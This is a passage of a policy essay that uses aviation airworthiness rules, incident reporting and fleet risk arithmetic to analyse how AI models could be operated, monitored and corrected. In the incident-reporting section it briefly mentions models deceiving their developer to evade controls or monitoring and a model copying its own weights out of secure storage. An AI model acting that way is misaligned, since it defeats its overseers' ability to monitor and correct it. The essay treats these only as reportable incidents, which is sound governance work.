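The FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate on 6 June and restored it on 13 July, after finding that the design complied. A maintenance error at one airline had therefore grounded every American operator's DC-10s for five weeks. The accident also led the FAA to revise the rule on instructions for continued airworthiness, along with companion rules for operators and mechanics. The NTSB went further, recommending that airlines analyse the hazards of any procedure that departs from the manufacturer's and involves important structure, and submit the procedure to the FAA for approval.

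American Airlines had engineers, a licence and authority from the FAA to carry out its own alterations, but it lacked McDonnell Douglas's knowledge of how little room there was for error. McDonnell Douglas had no power to make the airline follow its advice.

### Who operates a model?

An aircraft's operator possesses the aircraft, decides who flies it, keeps it airworthy and can ground it. With an AI model, these powers may belong to several companies, and who has them depends mainly on who holds the working copy.

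| Power | Developer runs the model | Cloud company hosts it under an agreement | Anyone runs published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | The developer, as far as its privacy terms allow. A deployer sees its own product | The host. The developer sees what the agreement gives it. A deployer sees its own product | Whoever runs the copy |
| Restrict users | The developer can close a customer's account, and a deployer can close a user's | The host can close a customer's account. The developer can insist only if the agreement allows | Whoever runs the copy, for that copy only |
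| Apply an update | The developer, for everyone at once | The developer supplies it and the host installs it | Whoever runs the copy, if they hear of it and want it |
| Stop the service | The developer, for everyone. A deployer can switch off its own product | The host, for its customers. The developer may be able to end the agreement | Each person, for their own copy. Nobody can stop them all |

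When the developer runs the model, a deployer is like a tour company that charters an aircraft with its crew, chooses the destination and looks after the passengers. The developer then maintains its own design, with no separate organisation involved. An airline must at least keep its inspectors separate from its mechanics, and a developer could do the same by having a separate team approve each change to its serving system. This would not catch every fault, since reviewers at Anthropic passed the bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning.

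A cloud host can depart from the designer's procedure to save money, as American did, for instance by quantizing the weights. A rule like section 121.363 would make the host responsible for the condition of its copy even if it rented the machines from somebody else. A rule like the one in Part-145 would also be useful. The host would test that the model behaves at least as well before changing the precision or the serving software, and would tell the developer about the change. A developer can already ask for both requirements in its agreement with the host.

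With published weights, everyone who runs a copy is an operator. EU lawmakers touched on this in July 2026, when they banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) distinguishes companies by how much control they keep over their systems. For a company that keeps effective control, for instance through a web interface, adequate safeguards could include monitoring and reporting misuse. If people get round the safeguards, the company must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. It is fair not to demand the impossible, but this lets a developer reduce its later duties by giving up control, so more would have to depend on what it does before release.

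### What EU law requires of deployers

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act is the closest equivalent in AI law to an airline's duties. It covers deployers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applicants or serve as a safety component of a medical device. Deployers must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a law firm's summary, adds that they must assign competent people to oversee the system, support them, maintain data quality and monitor how the system operates. If they find a risk, they must inform the relevant parties and suspend use.

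Other duties protect the people affected. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses such a system on them, and public bodies must register. Two more paragraphs, reproduced by activeMind.legal, require deployers to tell people when a system in certain listed fields makes or helps make decisions about them, and to cooperate with the authorities.

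Like an airline, a deployer under Article 26 must follow instructions, monitor the system and stop using it when something is wrong. But Article 26 requires no equivalent of the airline's manual or its second inspector, and a deployer needs no licence to begin. The Article also does not apply to an ordinary chatbot outside the high-risk categories, however many people use it.

Article 26 does not apply to anyone yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. The July amendments moved it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for those that come under EU product-safety law. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030. Aviation has no such exemption, so an airline must maintain a 40-year-old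 aircraft under today's operating rules. If replacing the model inside a recruitment tool does not count as a significant change, a deployer could run a 2029 model in a 2027 product and never come under Article 26.

*Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (Angene, 2026) explains that the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied to providers and deployers since 2 August 2026.

### Deployers without an airline's competence

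An airline has engineers, a manual and a certificate that the FAA can take away. A dentist who uses a model to answer patients' emails has none of these, so giving dentists an operator's duties may seem pointless.

EU lawmakers have accepted some of this. The AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Lawmakers have since weakened this to a duty to take measures that help staff learn, with no guaranteed level for any individual. They reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones in particular.

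Aviation also has amateur operators. A weekend pilot is primarily responsible for maintaining a two-seater but cannot overhaul its engine, and so pays a licensed mechanic to do it. People can therefore be responsible for work they lack the skill to do, as long as they can hire someone qualified. AI has no licensed mechanics, but the model's host could fill that role.

The dentist, though, could not supervise a host the way an airline supervises a workshop, because the airline has to be directly in charge of its contractor's work and no dental practice will have that control over a cloud company. When a model runs on somebody else's machines, whoever runs those machines has to be responsible for keeping it in its approved condition. If regulators want to license anyone, they should start with the hosts, because there are far fewer hosts than deployers.

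Small deployers are also badly placed to notice rare faults. An airline with only two twin-engined aircraft on those long routes would log about 16,000 engine hours a year, so a single shutdown would put it over even the looser limit, whether the engines were bad or the airline was unlucky. A dentist who sends 3,000 emails a year will probably never see a fault that affects one answer in 20,000. Somebody has to pool the experience of many deployers, and only the host or the developer can do this.

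The remaining duties depend on knowing the operator's work. The dentist can decide that the model may book appointments but not advise on painkillers, have a receptionist read its replies, and turn it off if it starts giving false opening hours. None of this takes an engineer, and neither the host nor the developer can do it from outside, so the objection fails for these duties.

It is much stronger against a hospital that downloads published weights and runs them on its own server. The hospital is both host and deployer, and may have nobody who would notice that an out-of-date chat template was making the model's answers worse. One solution would be to treat the hospital like the private aircraft owner and let it run its own copy for high-risk work only if it hired an approved company to install, test and update the model. No such approval exists, and a regulator would first have to find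 out that the hospital had a copy.

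## Getting defect reports back to the designer

Most faults in airliners are found by people who do not work for the designer. ICAO requires countries to ensure that reports of these faults reach the type certificate holder, and leaves the details to each country. The EU sets out its details in point 21.A.3A of its design and production rules, which EASA publishes with its guidance. The point covers anyone who holds, or has applied for, a type certificate, a supplemental type certificate or approval for a major repair design, among others. Holders of approvals for minor changes and minor repairs are exempt, because these by definition have no appreciable effect on airworthiness.

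### From a first report to a finished analysis

The holder must run a system that collects, investigates and analyses reports. These include reports of failures and defects that might affect airworthiness, and of errors, near misses and hazards that have so far done no damage. Because many reports come from outside, the holder must tell every known operator how to send them.

EASA expects the holder to examine trends as well as single events. The holder should analyse failure rates, notice parts that airlines remove early, and compare experience in service with what it assumed at certification. If the holder assumed that a pump would fail once in 100,000 hours, ten failures in 200,000 hours are too many, at five times the assumed rate, even if every aircraft landed safely.

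For a few systems, the holder must report on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, some aircraft have equipment that makes the vapour in their fuel tanks less likely to ignite. The holder normally reports on that equipment's reliability every six months for the first five years in service.

Other companies also have to pass on what they find. A manufacturer that discovers it has released parts that differ from the approved design must tell the design holder, and the two investigate together. A workshop that suspects a design fault but lacks the data or competence to judge it can send the question to the type certificate holder.

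The holder must notify EASA as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours, when it finds that an occurrence has led or may lead to an *unsafe condition*. This is broadly a defect that could cause death, serious injury or a large loss of safety margin. If the hazard is immediate and particularly significant, such as a burst engine that damages the aircraft's main structure, the holder must alert the agency at once by the fastest means it has and send the full written report within the same 72 hours.

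Suppose a workshop reports a cracked door hinge on 1 March, and on 10 March the holder's engineers conclude that the door might come off in flight. The holder must report this to EASA by 13 March. If it sends the report that day, a follow-up is due by 12 April. The follow-up gives the engineers' latest view on whether the condition is unsafe, what they know of the cause and what they are doing about it. If the condition is confirmed as unsafe, the follow-up must also include a risk assessment that supports either continued flying until a correction is ready or immediate protective measures. The target date for the complete analysis is 13 June, three months after the notification, but EASA warns that a rushed analysis can miss the root cause.

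The 72-hour deadline runs from when the holder identifies the possible unsafe condition, so it did not limit the nine days its engineers spent considering the hinge. A slow or incurious company could take much longer. The main protection against this is the separate duty to have a working system for collecting and analysing reports, which EASA can inspect before anything goes wrong.

The American rule, 14 CFR 21.3, has a shorter deadline and a narrower scope. Once a type certificate holder determines that a failure, malfunction or defect has caused one of thirteen listed occurrences, it has 24 hours to tell the FAA, with extra time over weekends and holidays. These occurrences include engine failures, fires that start in faulty equipment and significant defects in the main structure. The holder must also report a defect that could cause one of them if the product has already left its factory.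 It need not report problems that it determines came from improper maintenance or use, or that someone else has already reported to the FAA. The rule sets no 30-day follow-up, and the holder reports the results of its investigation when the FAA asks for them.

A list quickly shows a busy engineer what counts, but it leaves out whatever its drafters did not think of. EASA tells companies not to treat the EU's list of mandatory occurrences as complete. The American exception for bad maintenance is also risky. Continental blamed its two cracked DC-10 flanges on mechanics' errors, and a designer that accepted such an explanation would have nothing to report under this rule.

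### Protecting the person who reports

Many useful reports begin with someone admitting a mistake. Under 21.A.3A, a company that reports to the authorities must protect the confidentiality of the person who raised the problem and of anyone the report mentions. EASA's guidance also calls for an internal scheme that encourages staff to report frankly. The company should keep every safety-related report, because a report's significance may become clear only later.

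In aviation, the principle behind this is called *just culture*. SKYbrary's *Just Culture Manifesto* defines it as a culture in which front-line staff are not punished for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable.

The mechanics in Tulsa did not formally tell American's engineers that they had changed the sequence. Whatever stopped them, a mechanic who expects to be punished for departing from a written procedure has one more reason to keep quiet, and the engineers then miss a warning that nobody else can give them.

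*Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025) draws on interviews with five people in aviation, where just culture is a legal requirement, and fifteen laboratory workers, who have no such protection. The laboratory workers were extremely reluctant to report. This is what one would expect if people fear blame, but twenty interviews cannot show how much of the difference is due to the law, and laboratories differ from airlines in many other ways.

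These protections are for individuals. The company still has to correct the defect, and passengers can still sue it.

### What AI developers must report

In 2024 no law required frontier developers to report incidents as aircraft designers do. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers tell governments, independent experts and one another about near misses and harm their systems had caused. Only developers that contributed information would receive any from the others. Lawmakers have since taken up the idea of reporting to government but mostly left out the exchange between developers.

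The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, in practice the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) dates this duty from 2 August 2025 and the Commission's power to enforce it from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets reporting deadlines in days. Signing the code is voluntary, and a provider that has not signed must still report, but without these fixed deadlines.

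California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, along with an agreement to bring it closer to California's law. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, point 21.A.3A | Holders of design approvals | An occurrence that has led or may lead to an unsafe condition | 72 hours after identifying the possible unsafe condition | EASA |
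| US, 14 CFR 21.3 | Type certificate holders and certain others | A defect that has caused, or in a released product could cause, a listed occurrence | 24 hours after determining this | FAA |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | A serious incident that the model led to, directly or indirectly | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
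| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" of one of four kinds | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services. Imminent risks go to a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | A safety incident, in terms close to California's | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

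California's four kinds of incident are theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that does the same, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and a model deceiving its own developer. A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. If one person died after following a chatbot's medical advice, a developer that had signed the EU code would have ten days to report the death after learning that its model was involved. California's narrower categories would probably not cover the same death.

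The aviation rules cover defects that might hurt someone, whereas the European Commission's code mainly covers harm that has already happened. If a model gave a laboratory technician instructions that would release a toxic gas, and a colleague noticed in time, the code would class this as a *near miss*, meaning that a serious incident could have happened but did not. An aircraft designer that learned of a comparable fault would have to report it if the fault might kill somebody next time. Under the code, developers report patterns of near misses only when they analyse a serious incident that can reasonably be connected to those patterns. The code does count a cybersecurity breach as an incident in itself, including one where a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

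California is closer to aviation on this point. A developer there must report a model that uses deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt. The duty applies if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

There is a good argument for leaving the trigger at least partly open, as EASA does. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that capabilities may emerge after a model's release and lead to kinds of incident that nobody anticipated. The objection is that a model that answers a billion questions a week will produce an enormous number of answers that might have hurt someone, and an office that received them all would learn little. Developers could deal with this as aircraft designers do, by collecting near misses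 themselves and reporting only those that point to a dangerous fault.

The deadlines for finishing also differ. An EU signatory's first report covers what happened, who suffered harm and what the signatory is doing. The signatory must then send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after the incident is resolved, meaning that corrective measures have been adopted. EASA's three months run from the first notification. A signatory that was slow to adopt corrective measures would postpone its final report, although the AI Office would see from the updates that the case was still open.

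Under all five rules, the deadline runs from when the company itself learns or decides something. A developer that never looks for incidents therefore faces few deadlines. To address this, the EU code calls for signatories to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and downstream companies to report. This resembles the aircraft designer's duty to tell airlines where to send reports, but the developer often has much less evidence than an aircraft designer who can examine a damaged part.

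### What the developer can see

Some business customers arrange for the developer to keep none of their prompts or answers. The developer's machines still process each request, so an automatic filter can block a dangerous one as it arrives, and the billing system can count the requests. But if a customer reports a week later that the model recommended ten times the safe dose of a drug, the developer has no record of the conversation to examine.

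The developer can then only partly meet the code's requirements for a final report, which should describe, to the best of its knowledge, the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs behind them. The deployer may have its own copy of the conversations, and a contract could require it to keep recent ones and hand over the relevant ones after a serious incident. Airliners already have something similar in the cockpit voice recorder, which continually records over its oldest material. Investigators normally listen to the recordings only after an accident or serious incident.

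Keeping everything would make investigation easier but considerably reduce privacy. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to the surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. It is unsettled whether existing privacy law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, allows enough monitoring for effective enforcement.

When a cloud company hosts the model, the host may know more than the developer. According to Ansari, Google's Vertex AI logs prompts and responses for 60 days for certain models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, regardless of the developer's own retention practices. Google also runs its own check for suspected child sexual abuse material on images that customers send to Claude through Vertex. Anthropic might not learn of a problem that Google found.

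The EU's rule for aircraft manufacturers would suit hosts well. A host that found it had been serving a badly configured copy would have to tell the developer, and the two would work out together whether the difference was dangerous. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act similarly requires deployers of high-risk systems to notify the provider of a serious incident before they notify the authorities. But Article 26 does not apply yet, and the provider of a hospital's diagnostic system may not have developed the model inside it, so the report might not reach the people who can retrain the model.

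If the weights are public, the developer receives almost no defect reports automatically. Ansari notes that a model running on a customer's own machine, with no connection to a commercial service, has no shared point where anyone could monitor it. EASA only requires designers to inform the operators they know of, and a developer that has published weights knows few of its operators. It can post a reporting address on the download page and watch the news, forums and research papers for defects. It may hear from people who stumble on a fault, but it will not hear from people who use the model for fraud.

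Calculating a failure rate requires a count of uses as well as a full set of complaints. Forty reports of dangerous dosage advice would be alarming if the model had answered 10,000 questions about dosage, a rate of one in 250, but less alarming if it had answered 10 million, a rate of one in 250,000. A developer that runs its own model can count requests even when it keeps no text, though it may be unable to tell how many were about drugs. A host can do the same for its customers, but nobody has a count of uses for downloaded weights.

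A regulator could therefore ask developers and hosts for reports similar to the six-monthly fuel-tank reports, comparing how often their safety filters had failed in service with the rate they had expected from pre-release tests. Nobody could compile an equivalent report for the public copies.

Developers also need to record what was running when a defect occurred. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that every incident report identify the exact model and system version, and that developers and deployers keep a log of changes. A report that gave only the model's name would not have identified any of the changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026.

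### Who should investigate?

The EU's AI Act leaves the first investigation of an incident largely to the company that may have caused it. According to Ansari's summary, *Incident Reporting and Investigation under the AI Act* (Chatzipanagiotis, 2026) draws on aviation to propose separating reports from liability and creating independent investigation authorities. Ansari adds that airlines, regulators and investigators have to be separate institutions, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

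The DC-10 accident supports the argument for independence. If the FAA had led the investigation, it would have been judging its own certification of the design and its own supervision of American Airlines. The NTSB, which neither certifies aircraft nor supervises airlines, could criticise the designer, the airline and the FAA's supervision of both.

AI has no body with that role and those powers. The closest EU equivalent is a panel of independent scientists that can issue an alert about a general-purpose model. An alert may prompt the AI Office to evaluate the model and the Commission to request access. *The Law of Stop* points out that the panel cannot compel access itself or require anyone to act on its findings. In the United States, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend improvements.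 StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* reports on a framework that the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme, designed for Utah.

An investigator would need rights to evidence as well as independence. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers serious incidents in high-risk systems, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hinder later findings about the cause (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). This could conflict with the need to stop a fault quickly, but the developer can save an exact copy of the software and then correct the version in service. For severe incidents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests giving investigators secure access so that they can reconstruct what happened. An AI investigator could also run the same weights many times to see how often the fault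 recurred, which an air accident investigator cannot do with a wrecked aircraft.

Separating reports from liability would be harder. In aviation, information from major accident investigations may be used only to improve safety. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) cites the EU rule against using this information to punish individuals or pursue legal claims against organisations. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) lists making providers take responsibility for their systems as one purpose of reporting. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a frank report might later help someone suing the company. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but that does not stop a claimant from using the facts in it.

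A stronger shield could leave injured people without evidence. After a crash, lawyers can obtain maintenance records and engineers' emails from sources outside the safety investigation. After a harmful conversation with a chatbot, the only record may be on the developer's servers, and a broad rule could prevent a family from obtaining it. A narrower rule would protect the developer's analysis and the names of staff who spoke up, but let courts obtain the original conversation and the change log. This would preserve most of the incentive to be candid, because investigators learn most from what engineers are willing to explain.

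The EU code's examples of a healthy risk culture include making sure that employees know how to raise concerns and not retaliating against those who take information about systemic risks to the authorities. California also protects whistleblowers. These rules do more to help an engineer who thinks the company is hiding a danger than one who is deciding whether to report their own mistake, such as misconfiguring a server.

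A voluntary system could help there. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed an AI incident reporting hub modelled partly on the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, which covers harm and situations likely to cause it. Pilots and mechanics send reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes identifying details before sharing the information. An AI version could accept reports from a host's engineer or a dentist's receptionist, neither of whom has a duty to report under the laws in the table.

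It is also unclear whether an aviation-style investigator could cope with AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AI incident databases cover many industries and lack aviation's means of investigation. A wrong diagnosis and an automated cyberattack call for different experts. This is more a reason to borrow specialists for each case than to have no investigator, since the NTSB already handles railway, shipping and pipeline accidents as well as air crashes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) stresses that collecting reports does not reduce risk by itself, and describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage. Investigators would have to develop their methods on the job, as the first air accident investigators did.

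National investigators of AI incidents would have to leave most cases to the companies. According to *Robot Accident Investigation*, airlines and hospitals carry out hundreds or thousands of investigations a year themselves, often in days or weeks, while national bodies take months or years over the most serious accidents. A frontier developer could likewise investigate faults in its own service.

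Deliberate misuse fits aviation's approach least well. Just culture is based on the assumption that most people involved in an accident were trying to do their jobs, and it does not protect anyone who meant to cause harm. When a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the police will want the conversation as evidence, and the developer may have to hand it over even if its incident report is protected. The developer's engineers could still be protected when they explain how the criminal got past their filters.

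## Calculating how quickly a defect must be corrected

Once a defect report reaches the type certificate holder, someone must decide whether the defect is dangerous enough to require a correction and how long the aircraft can keep flying without one. Regulators in Europe and the United States use arithmetic for part of this decision.

### What makes a condition unsafe

EASA requires factual evidence of an unsafe condition, from service, analysis or tests. Usually the evidence shows that an event may occur that would kill people or seriously reduce the ability of the aircraft or its crew to cope with adverse conditions. A serious reduction could be, for example, a large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to work reliably, or a serious injury to someone on board. The holder can answer such evidence by showing that the event is rare enough to meet the certification rules, which limit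 a single catastrophic failure condition to one occurrence per billion flight hours.

An unacceptable risk to people outside the aircraft also counts, as does a fault in equipment meant to help people survive a crash, such as an emergency exit.

A design can meet every certification rule and still be unsafe. Certification relies on predictions about how metal will fatigue, how often components will fail and how well crews will follow procedures, and any of these can turn out to be wrong. If a mechanic's or pilot's mistake caused the problem, EASA advises checking whether the design made the mistake easy, whether the manuals were clear and whether the same mistake had happened before. On the DC-10, both Continental's cracked flanges and the 0.08-inch clearance would have been relevant to these checks.

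### EASA's allowance for each aircraft

Airlines can often keep flying an aircraft with an unsafe condition for a limited time. EASA's guidance for large passenger aircraft derives the limit from a target of no more than one catastrophe caused by airworthiness problems in 10 million flight hours. The target excludes crashes with other causes, such as pilot error.

The target is based on accident records. *AMJ25.1309*, guidance under an earlier European certification code, put serious accidents from operational and airframe causes at about one per million hours. It attributed about 10% of them to aircraft systems, or one per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness instead says that systems were causing four accidents per 10 million hours and that the target was meant as an improvement. Regulators then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that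 could cause a fatal accident. Dividing the target among them gives the limit of one per billion hours for each.

EASA takes 60,000 flight hours as a typical aircraft's life. Over that life the target allows

60,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.006 catastrophes,

or six chances in 1,000 of losing the aircraft. EASA assigns three-quarters of this to the basic design and keeps a quarter, 0.0015, for defects that come to light in service. It expects that an aircraft might have ten of these in its life, so each may add 0.00015. If a defect adds *r* catastrophes per flight hour, the aircraft uses up that share in

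*T* = 0.00015 / *r* hours.

EASA chose a quarter by judgement. It considered an aircraft that spent a tenth of its life at ten times the normal risk. The aircraft's average risk would nearly double (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9), which EASA thought might not be in the public interest. An increase of about a third over the basic design risk seemed acceptable, and an increase of that size makes up a quarter of the total risk (1/3 ÷ 4/3 = 1/4).

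| Catastrophes the defect adds per flight hour (*r*) | Average time to correction | At 3,000 flight hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,750 hours | 15 months |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,500 hours | 6 months |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 hours | About 5 weeks |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 hours | About 18 days |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 75 hours | About 9 days |

The table stops at 2 × 10⁻⁶ because EASA sets its cut-off there. Above that risk, the airline must ground the aircraft, except perhaps for a specially authorised flight to bring it home empty. The formula alone would let an aircraft fly for 15 hours at a risk of 10⁻⁵ per hour. That would use no more of the lifetime allowance than any other defect, but the passengers on those flights would face 100 times the target risk. Even at EASA's cut-off, the defect is twice as likely to cause a catastrophe as all other causes combined, including pilot error.

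For a fleet, *T* is the average time to correction. If workshops correct the aircraft at a steady pace and the average is 300 hours, the last aircraft flies about 600 hours before it is corrected. Engineers must also assign the risk to the aircraft that may have the defect. Suppose a bad batch of bolts went into 50 aircraft out of 500. If the holder knows which 50, it must calculate *r* for those alone. It may average the risk over all 500 only if it doesn't know which aircraft have the bolts.

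### Why large fleets get less time

The allowance of 0.00015 is the same whether an airline has the only aircraft of its type or there are thousands. Across 100 aircraft, one defect could add 0.015 expected catastrophes before everyone had corrected it. Across 2,000 it could add 0.3, which means about a one-in-four chance of at least one crash that the holder already knew how to prevent. EASA therefore sets a second limit of 0.1 for the whole affected fleet during the correction period. With *N* aircraft,

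*N* × *r* × *T* ≤ 0.1.

For a defect with *r* = 5 × 10⁻⁷, the first formula allows an average of 300 hours per aircraft. But if 2,000 aircraft have the defect, the fleet adds 0.001 expected catastrophes for every hour that each aircraft flies, and reaches the limit after 100 hours. At 3,000 hours a year, that is about 12 days, a third of the time the first formula allows.

The fleet limit is the stricter one when *N* is greater than 0.1 ÷ 0.00015, or about 667 aircraft, whatever the value of *r*. Doubling a fleet above that size halves the time allowed for correction.

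EASA has a similar scale for *hazardous* failures, which are one step below catastrophic and might kill or seriously injure a few people on board. It tolerates more of these, with a fleet limit of 0.5.

Before using either scale, engineers should immediately reduce the risk in any way they can, such as ordering inspections, giving crews a new drill or keeping the aircraft off certain routes. They then estimate the remaining risk on reasonably cautious assumptions and compare the proposed schedule with the time allowed. EASA treats the time allowed as a theoretical maximum and warns against using it to delay a correction that airlines could make sooner without great expense or disruption. It considers what the public would lose if aircraft stopped flying, but cost savings cannot justify significantly exceeding the safety target in the long term.

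### The FAA's method

The FAA's equivalent is the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), introduced in 2011. The FAA's draft policy statement, *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, says that before then its engineers relied on judgement, except for problems with engines and auxiliary power units. The FAA released that draft and a revised handbook in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). SAE's *ARP5150B Safety Assessment of Transport Airplanes in Commercial Service* (2026), revised in August, provides guidance for engineers outside the FAA.

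EASA's formula begins once somebody has found an unsafe condition. TARAM also helps the FAA decide whether it has one. According to the draft FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, the expected number of deaths from a defect that strikes at a constant rate is

*F* × *U* × *N* × *T* × *C* × *I* × *E*.

*F* is the rate of the failure per flight hour, *U* the hours each aircraft flies per day, *N* the number of aircraft and *T* the number of days. *C* is the chance that the failure leads to an accident, *I* the share of people on board who die in such an accident, and *E* the number of people on board.

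If an aircraft carries fewer than 150 people, the FAA leaves out *E* and counts *weighted events*. An accident that kills everyone aboard counts as one event, and an accident that kills half counts as half an event. This stops a small aircraft from seeming safer because fewer people can die in it.

The FAA's guideline for taking action is three expected deaths, or 0.02 weighted events, over the remaining life of the fleet. Its guideline for the risk to one person is one death in 10 million flight hours. The FAA applies the fleet guidelines again to the period of correction. They fall to one death or 0.0067 events when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger flight, as it was after the first 737 MAX crash in 2018. If a person's risk during that period exceeds one in a million per flight hour, the FAA considers urgent action, and if it exceeds one in 100,000, the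 aircraft should not carry passengers.

The handbook works through an invented example. Capacitors in an aircraft's entertainment system have short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours, or about once in a million. One of the nine burned through its metal case. The engineer estimates that one burn-through in 20 would start a fire that the crew could not control, and that nine such fires in ten would bring the aircraft down. The chance that a short circuit leads to a crash is therefore

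1/9 × 1/20 × 9/10 = 0.005.

A crash of this kind kills 68% of those on board. The fleet will average 335 aircraft, each flying 2.1 hours a day, for another 33 years. This gives 0.03 weighted events, which is above the guideline of 0.02, although the risk to one passenger is only about 3.5 in a billion per hour. The defect needs correcting mainly because so many flights remain. The manufacturer proposes to finish the corrections in three years, with aircraft waiting two years on average. That would add 0.003 weighted events, well within the guideline.

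EASA's calculation is different but leads to a similar decision. The defect adds about 5.2 catastrophes per billion hours, roughly five times the certification limit for one failure condition, so it would probably count as unsafe. But the formula for *T* would allow about 29,000 hours to correct it, or nearly 38 years at this aircraft's low rate of use. EASA's warning against needless delay would be the only reason to correct it sooner.

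The two regulators also handle uncertainty differently. EASA wants cautious assumptions, while the FAA wants the best estimate, because exaggerating one risk can divert its engineers from a worse one. For a failure that has never happened, the handbook suggests dividing 0.693 by the hours flown so far, which gives the failure rate at which there would have been an even chance of seeing no failures by now.

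Parts that wear out need more work, since they fail more often as they age. The FAA usually describes them with a Weibull curve, in which the share that has failed by age *t* is

1 − exp(−(*t*/*η*)^*β*).

Here *η* is the age by which about 63% of parts have failed, and *β* determines how quickly the failure rate rises. For fatigue cracks in aluminium the FAA uses *β* = 4, which makes the rate eight times as high at twice the age. Engineers can check the calculation against the accident record. If it predicts several accidents to date and there have been none, it is too pessimistic.

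TARAM is only one part of the decision. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review board can weigh other factors, and only the head of the FAA can ground a type. The evaluation found TARAM's basic definitions reasonable but its treatment of software weak, with no documented way to estimate the probability of software errors. It also found no explicit guidance on how decision-makers should allow for uncertainty in the results. The draft handbook partly corrects this by recommending that engineers repeat the calculation with high and low values.

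### The fleet limit applied to a model

EASA's definition of an unsafe condition would suit AI models quite well. It covers people outside the aircraft, which matters because the people a model harms are often not its users. It also covers protective equipment that has stopped working, so a safety filter that no longer blocked requests for help with poisons would count as an unsafe condition even if nobody had yet been poisoned.

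The fleet limit allows much less time to correct a model than an aircraft. Suppose, using invented figures, that a defect gives each session with a model a one-in-a-billion chance of causing severe harm, and that people hold a billion sessions a day. The expected harm is one case a day, so a limit of 0.1 cases means that sessions must move to a corrected model within 2.4 hours on average.

One in a billion per flight hour is also the certification limit for a catastrophic failure condition. At that rate, 2,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take more than 16 years to reach 0.1. A session is not equivalent to a flight hour, and severe harm to one person is not equivalent to the loss of an airliner. But even with EASA's looser limit of 0.5 for hazardous failures, the developer would have only 12 hours to correct the defect.

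No developer could retrain and test a frontier model in that time. But a developer could follow EASA's order of work and reduce the risk before correcting the cause. If a new filter stopped 99% of the dangerous answers, *r* would fall to one in 100 billion and the time allowed for the correction would grow to ten days. Disabling the tool or feature that caused the problem might allow more time.

This calculation assumes that the developer can reach every copy. Suppose it corrects its own service, which handles 90% of sessions, in an hour, while outside hosts handling the other 10% take ten days. The average correction time, weighted by sessions, is then nearly 25 hours, about ten times the limit, and almost all the expected harm comes from the slow hosts. If the weights are public, some people will never install the correction, and the expected harm will keep growing for as long as they use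 the old copy.

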